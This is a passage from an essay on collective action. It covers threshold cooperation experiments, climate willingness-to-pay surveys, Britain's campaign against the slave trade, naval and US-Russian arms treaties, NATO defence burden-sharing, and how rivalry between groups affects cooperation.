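In all three groups, more people cooperated when the gains from cooperating were larger. A greater temptation to defect reduced cooperation by about ten points, but only among people who played several games and could compare them, as in Tokyo. Risk made little difference. Players also tended to cooperate more when they expected the other player to cooperate.

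This is the opposite of Barrett's paradox, probably because a player in a two-person game has no third party to leave the work to. The players earned only a few dollars each, but the Cape Town study is the main reason to think that larger sums would not change the pattern.

### A known chance of losing everything

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in which the stake is what the group loses if it misses a shared target. Six students each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The group had to collect €120, an average of €20 each. If it did, the players kept the rest of their money. If it did not, their contributions were not refunded, and they also lost the rest with a probability they had known from the start. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

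| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Average kept if nobody pays | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the risk was higher. At a 10% risk, though, a group that missed the target did better on average than one that reached it, so missing it was not a failure to cooperate. At 50%, the two outcomes were equal on average. Reaching the target was clearly better only at 90%, and half of the groups still fell short, most of them narrowly.

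A narrow failure is the worst result, because the players have paid most of the cost and still face the loss. When the risk of loss is 90%, a player who expects the others to pay €100 between them does best by paying €20. A player who thinks the others are unlikely to pay enough does better to stop paying. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt, and doubt about the others can make the group fail even if nobody is trying to cheat.

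Talking helps with that kind of doubt. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment with a similar game, groups did better when players could exchange messages. The messages kept cooperative players paying when the group fell behind, but did not change the behaviour of determined free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

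Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

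Suppose each player buys 15 chips, paying €1 for the cheap ones and €5 for the others. A player who bought none would save €6, but the group would have only 135 of the 150 chips it needs, and that player would lose €15 plus €0.75 in chip payments. So it is best to buy if the others do. If nobody else buys, a single player cannot reach 150 and each chip returns less than it costs, so it is best to buy none. The known threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, because every player is needed to prevent a loss much larger than the cost of helping.

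If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the first 100 lowers the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each member, and the usual payment adds €0.05. A chip thus costs its buyer €1 and earns them €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average threshold and the loss have not changed.

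The students behaved much as this reasoning implies. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player bought far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. With an uncertain threshold, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Only one of the ten groups bought more than the 100 needed for any chance of avoiding the loss, and it failed, as it had a 93% chance of doing.

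Players in these groups also made bigger promises. They proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged about 16 each, but bought about 8 each. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate talks, where governments agree on a common goal, pledge less than it requires, and may then do less than they pledged.

Knowing the threshold more precisely should eventually turn the game back into a stag hunt. An expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line. The last column gives their results.

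| Possible thresholds | What a €1 chip brings its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Behaviour changed where the theory predicted, but most groups failed even on the favourable side. Scientists would have to locate a threshold very precisely for the information to help, and even then it would help only some of the time.

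In these games players decided once, whereas governments can watch each other for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore used Milinski's ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university. Players whose group missed the threshold now always lost 90% of their remaining money. Nine of ten groups collected $120 when they knew this was the threshold, but three of ten did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Another ten groups started with that wide range and learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven of them collected at least $120. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance.

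Only two of the ten groups that received this precise warning collected the $132 needed to be completely safe, although it would have cost each player $22 of their initial $40. However, Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed more towards an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

In most of these games, the players were equal and the loss fell on those who had refused to pay. With climate change, much of the loss will fall on later generations and on countries that emitted little, so a known threshold might do less to persuade large emitters to cut emissions. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, also limits the argument to cases where avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs. In those cases, fear of catastrophe can take the place of a penalty for leaving a treaty.

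### Would people give up income for the climate?

Surveys can reach many more people than laboratory experiments can, but respondents don't have to give the money they say they would. In 2024 the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether respondents would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, and another 6% said they would give a smaller amount. People in poorer countries were generally more willing than people in rich ones.

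The survey also asked people to guess how many of their compatriots would give 1%. The average guess was 43%, and people guessed too low in every country. This could matter a great deal if the climate problem is partly one of assurance. Someone who would pay only if at least half of the others did would refuse if they expected 43% to pay but agree if they expected 69%, so a country full of such people could fail to act because each underestimated how many others would pay.

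But the guesses may be more accurate than they look. People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, and some of the 69% would probably not pay. A respondent who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many people actually would. One per cent is also a small sacrifice, and support falls as the price rises. In a 2018 American poll, 57% supported adding $1 a month to their electricity bill to combat climate change, but only 23% supported adding $40.

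In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary climate agreements. Support fell as the cost to households rose, and increased when more countries took part. Players in the threshold games also cared about both the size of the sacrifice and whether others would share it.

Correcting people's guesses about others has had mixed results. In a separate American study, Andre and colleagues let people divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who learned how many Americans try to fight global warming, or think that people should, gave more. Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in 11 countries underestimated the share of their compatriots who believe in human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 and 20.8 percentage points. Telling them the true figure made them slightly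 more willing to speak up about it but otherwise had almost no effect. Learning that others share a belief may not be enough to make someone expect them to contribute.

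## When have states borne large costs for a common aim?

The players in the last section's experiments risked a few dollars or, on television, a jackpot, but states have sometimes given up far more. Britain spent sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, the leading naval powers scrapped battleships, and the United States and Russia dismantled most of their nuclear weapons. In several of these cases, though, the parties gave up less than it appears, and rivalry with outsiders often makes people more willing to make sacrifices.

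### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves. British ships had carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Britain then spent sixty years trying to end every other country's slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

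| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trading, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

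The rows add up to 1.95%, not 1.8%, so the total is approximate. The patrols were the cheapest item. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, and its rivals took over much of it. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

Other countries did little in return. France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agreed in principle to end the slave trade, but for decades most governments refused to let British warships search their ships or later withdrew permission. Slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them. Ships carried an average of about 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Brazil stopped importing slaves only after Britain sent warships into its harbours in 1850, and Cuba banned imports in 1867. Britain was more cautious with stronger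 countries, and it backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and again in 1858.

International agreements therefore mostly failed in this case, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. Britain succeeded by paying the cost itself and coercing weaker states.

Domestic politics explains its persistence. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. Many of them believed that God would punish the nation for slavery. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters. From 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart in national elections, so both needed the Dissenters' votes. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the extra duties on foreign sugar, which would have let in sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell.

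Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the lack of foreign help may even have strengthened Britain's resolve. Countries in a joint effort tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share, whereas a country acting alone can treat the effort as a matter of national pride.

### Was it really a sacrifice?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian sugar economy was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape consider this thesis discredited because West Indian sugar production reached a record in 1805. The economic historian Joseph Inikori maintained in 2002 that the main arguments for an economic basis for abolition had survived the criticism.

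A narrower version of the self-interest argument is that Britain, having given up slave imports, wanted to deny them to its competitors. The West Indian planters did want this. But Britain put heavy pressure on other countries only from the late 1830s, when the planters had lost their political influence. Most other Britons would have paid more for sugar if the pressure had worked. French and American critics also suspected that Britain wanted to search ships to control the seas.

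Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of votes in Parliament on ending the patrols, which found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols.

But those votes concerned only the cheapest part of the campaign. The sugar duties were a harder test of the public's willingness to pay, because they cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Parliament then equalized the duties, after which slave-grown sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply.

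Kaufmann and Pape chose the campaign because it was the most expensive case they could find, and possibly the most successful. This one case refutes the claim that states never make large sacrifices for others, but it can't show how often they do. Their comparison with foreign aid suggests that such sacrifices are rare. From 1975 to 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in aid that did not require the recipient to buy from the donor. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a more critical reading of the campaign, warns against mythologising it and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

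A collection of successes also cannot show what caused them, which is the same problem as with Ostrom's long-lived villages. Arms limitation is more useful here because some attempts failed and can be compared with those that succeeded.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Germany rejected Churchill's proposed "naval holiday", a pause in building warships, before the First World War, but ten years later the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to one. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) totalling almost 1.9 million tons, some of them still under construction.

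The treaty of February 1922 kept most of this plan. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it stopped nearly all new construction for ten years.

The cuts were large, but building the ships would have been expensive too. Britain was deep in debt, the US Congress was reluctant to pay for a programme it had approved during the war, and the navy was taking nearly a third of Japan's budget. Each government would have liked to stop if the others did, so the situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Battleships also take years to build in well-known shipyards, so the treaty needed no inspectors to check for hidden ones.

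Competition continued in the ships that the treaty did not limit in number. It allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons each, and the navies began building them to that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the permitted size.

Japan's naval leaders had long resented the treaty's ratio, which gave them 60% of the American or British tonnage. They gained influence as Japan expanded in China, and in December 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits ended on the last day of 1936. The treaty had prevented a battleship race for about 15 years, but it did not last once Japan stopped accepting a lower limit than the United States and Britain.

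In 1932 about 60 countries met in Geneva to negotiate general disarmament. France wanted guarantees of its security before it disarmed, and Germany demanded equal treatment. Hitler withdrew Germany in October 1933, and the talks ended without an agreement.

### US-Russian nuclear treaties

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025) and about 12,187 by January 2026 (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). The United States and Russia still own more than 5,000 each.

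Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials often credit recent treaties with the fall in warhead numbers, although most of it happened in the 1990s. The Cold War had ended, and both countries had far more warheads than they thought they needed. Some of the deepest cuts involved no treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts about a week later. Neither side inspected the other's cuts.

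The last treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped sharing data. American officials still found no large-scale breach of the limits, although they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

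In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal reply. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) reports that President Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no temporary agreement. Russian officials said they would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

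According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading their existing missiles and bombers to capacity, but a build-up on that scale is highly unlikely. Bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks, while adding warheads to American submarines would take many months. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years.

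By late September the two countries had not begun talks on a replacement, and a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump met Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no negotiations on reductions (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Afterwards Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*).

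### What made restraint possible?

Having few parties seems to help. The Washington treaty had five members and New START two, while the 60 countries in Geneva failed to agree. But Britain and Germany also failed to agree in 1912, so having few parties is not enough.

States agree to matched cuts most easily when they are content with their relative strength. Germany in 1912 and Japan in 1934 rejected limits that would have kept them behind. China now gives a similar reason for refusing to join nuclear talks. Its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is much smaller than America's or Russia's, which gives it less motivation to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits would let China expand its arsenal, while equal percentage cuts would keep it far behind.

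Inspection matters more as cuts get deeper. Under a limit of 1,550 warheads, a country that hides 100 extra gains an advantage of about 6%. Under a limit of 100, the same cheating would double its arsenal. Deep nuclear cuts therefore fit the claim that large sacrifices make agreements fragile, because they increase the temptation to cheat unless inspection improves too. The unverified cuts of 1991 worked partly because both countries kept thousands of other warheads, so cheating would have gained them little.

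These agreements also saved their members money or removed weapons they no longer wanted, so restraint often cost little more than continuing the race, or cost less. This makes them weak evidence that states will keep promises that require sacrifice.

### Who pays in an alliance?

Allies often arm together against a common enemy, but each would rather the others paid. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treat defence as a good that protects every member at once. They conclude that an alliance will spend too little and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

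Suppose an alliance has one large member and five members half its size, and each unit of defence costs 20. If the alliance already has *D* units, the next one is worth 100 − *D* to the large member and half as much to each of the others. The large member buys 80 units and stops there, because another would be worth only the 20 it costs. The others value that next unit at only 10 each, so they buy none. Yet it would be worth 70 to the six of them together, and they would all gain if the alliance had about 94 units.

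The large member cannot easily force the others to pay. If it bought only 50 units, the other five would buy just 10 between them, because once the alliance has 60 units, another is worth only 20 to each of them. The alliance would end up with 60 units instead of 80.

NATO's spending in 1964 broadly fitted Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was small but spent 7.7% because it was fighting to keep its African colonies, and spending of that kind mostly benefits the country that pays for it. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys both the theory and its main rival, the joint product model, in which military spending buys some protection for every ally and some benefits for the payer alone.

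NATO's own figures, as a share of GDP, now fit the rival model better:

| Country | 2014 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Britain | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Germany | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Portugal | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Lithuania | 0.9% | 4.0% |

Lithuania's economy is about a three-hundredth the size of America's, so Olson and Zeckhauser's theory implies that it would leave most defence spending to the United States. Instead, it spends a larger share of its income on defence than the United States does. Poland and Lithuania both border Russian territory, and soldiers stationed there protect those two countries more than they protect Portugal. Poland and Lithuania may also doubt that the United States would defend them.

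In 2014 NATO members set a target of spending 2% of GDP on defence, which only three of them met that year. By 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to meet it. Russia's attacks on Ukraine and American threats to withhold protection both pushed spending up, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core military spending and 1.5% for related items such as infrastructure. Spain said it could meet its obligations with about 2.1%. To reach the core target alone, a country at 2% would have to spend another 1.5% of GDP a year, not much less than Britain spent on its campaign against the slave trade. No member faces a formal penalty for falling short, and in 2025 only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were above 3.5%.

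### Rivalry as a source of cooperation

NATO's recent spending seems to complicate the race-to-the-bottom argument, because competition with an outside rival can make members of a group cooperate more with one another.

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, tested this directly with 192 Finnish students. In one version, groups of four played the common-pot game from the Cape Town experiment. Each player had 20 units and got back only half a unit for every unit they contributed. In the second version, they paired the groups, and the group with the higher total earnings received twice the difference from the other. Each extra unit a player contributed then earned them another half a unit from the contest, which exactly cancelled the private loss.

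Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 251 units without the contest and 333 with it. These earnings imply that they contributed about a quarter of their money without the contest and two thirds with it. Groups changed after every round and players were anonymous, so they could not build a reputation or take revenge. They still reported more anger at free riders when groups competed.

Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. People trusted others more if they worked in firms facing more competition, lived in American states where competition had increased, or moved to more competitive industries. In the laboratory, some players received their share of the pot only if their group contributed at least as much as another group. These players contributed more than those without a rival group and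 afterwards reported more trust in people generally. The researchers doubt such a brief experience has lasting effects, but think years of working in a competitive firm might.

Competition between firms therefore need not make people selfish, though the example of the garment makers might suggest that it does. A firm whose workers cheat one another may lose to one whose workers cooperate. But *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews research with conflicting results and concludes that the effect depends on the institutions in which people compete. For example, if buyers can see which sellers have been honest, competition rewards honesty.

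The gain in Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment also depended on what the contributions produced. The pot created wealth, and the contest only moved money between groups. If contributions had instead bought weapons useful only against the other group, and everyone had given all 20 units, the weapons would have cancelled out and every player would have ended up with nothing. If no one had contributed, each player would have kept 20 units. Better cooperation within each group would therefore have made both poorer, and an actual war would have destroyed still more. Puurtinen and Mappes warn that group competition can be destructive to both sides in this way.

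Charles Darwin thought that tribes with many brave and loyal members would have defeated others. Biologists still dispute whether this could have made people altruistic, because free riders do better than altruists within any one tribe, as *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* explains. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated early human groups and found that altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders were each unlikely to spread alone but could spread together, because hostility led to wars and groups with more altruists won them.

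Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies of people who had lived through recent wars. They reported in 2016 that those exposed to more violence tended to cooperate more and join more local groups afterwards, though some of the studies suggested that they became more generous mainly towards people on their own side.
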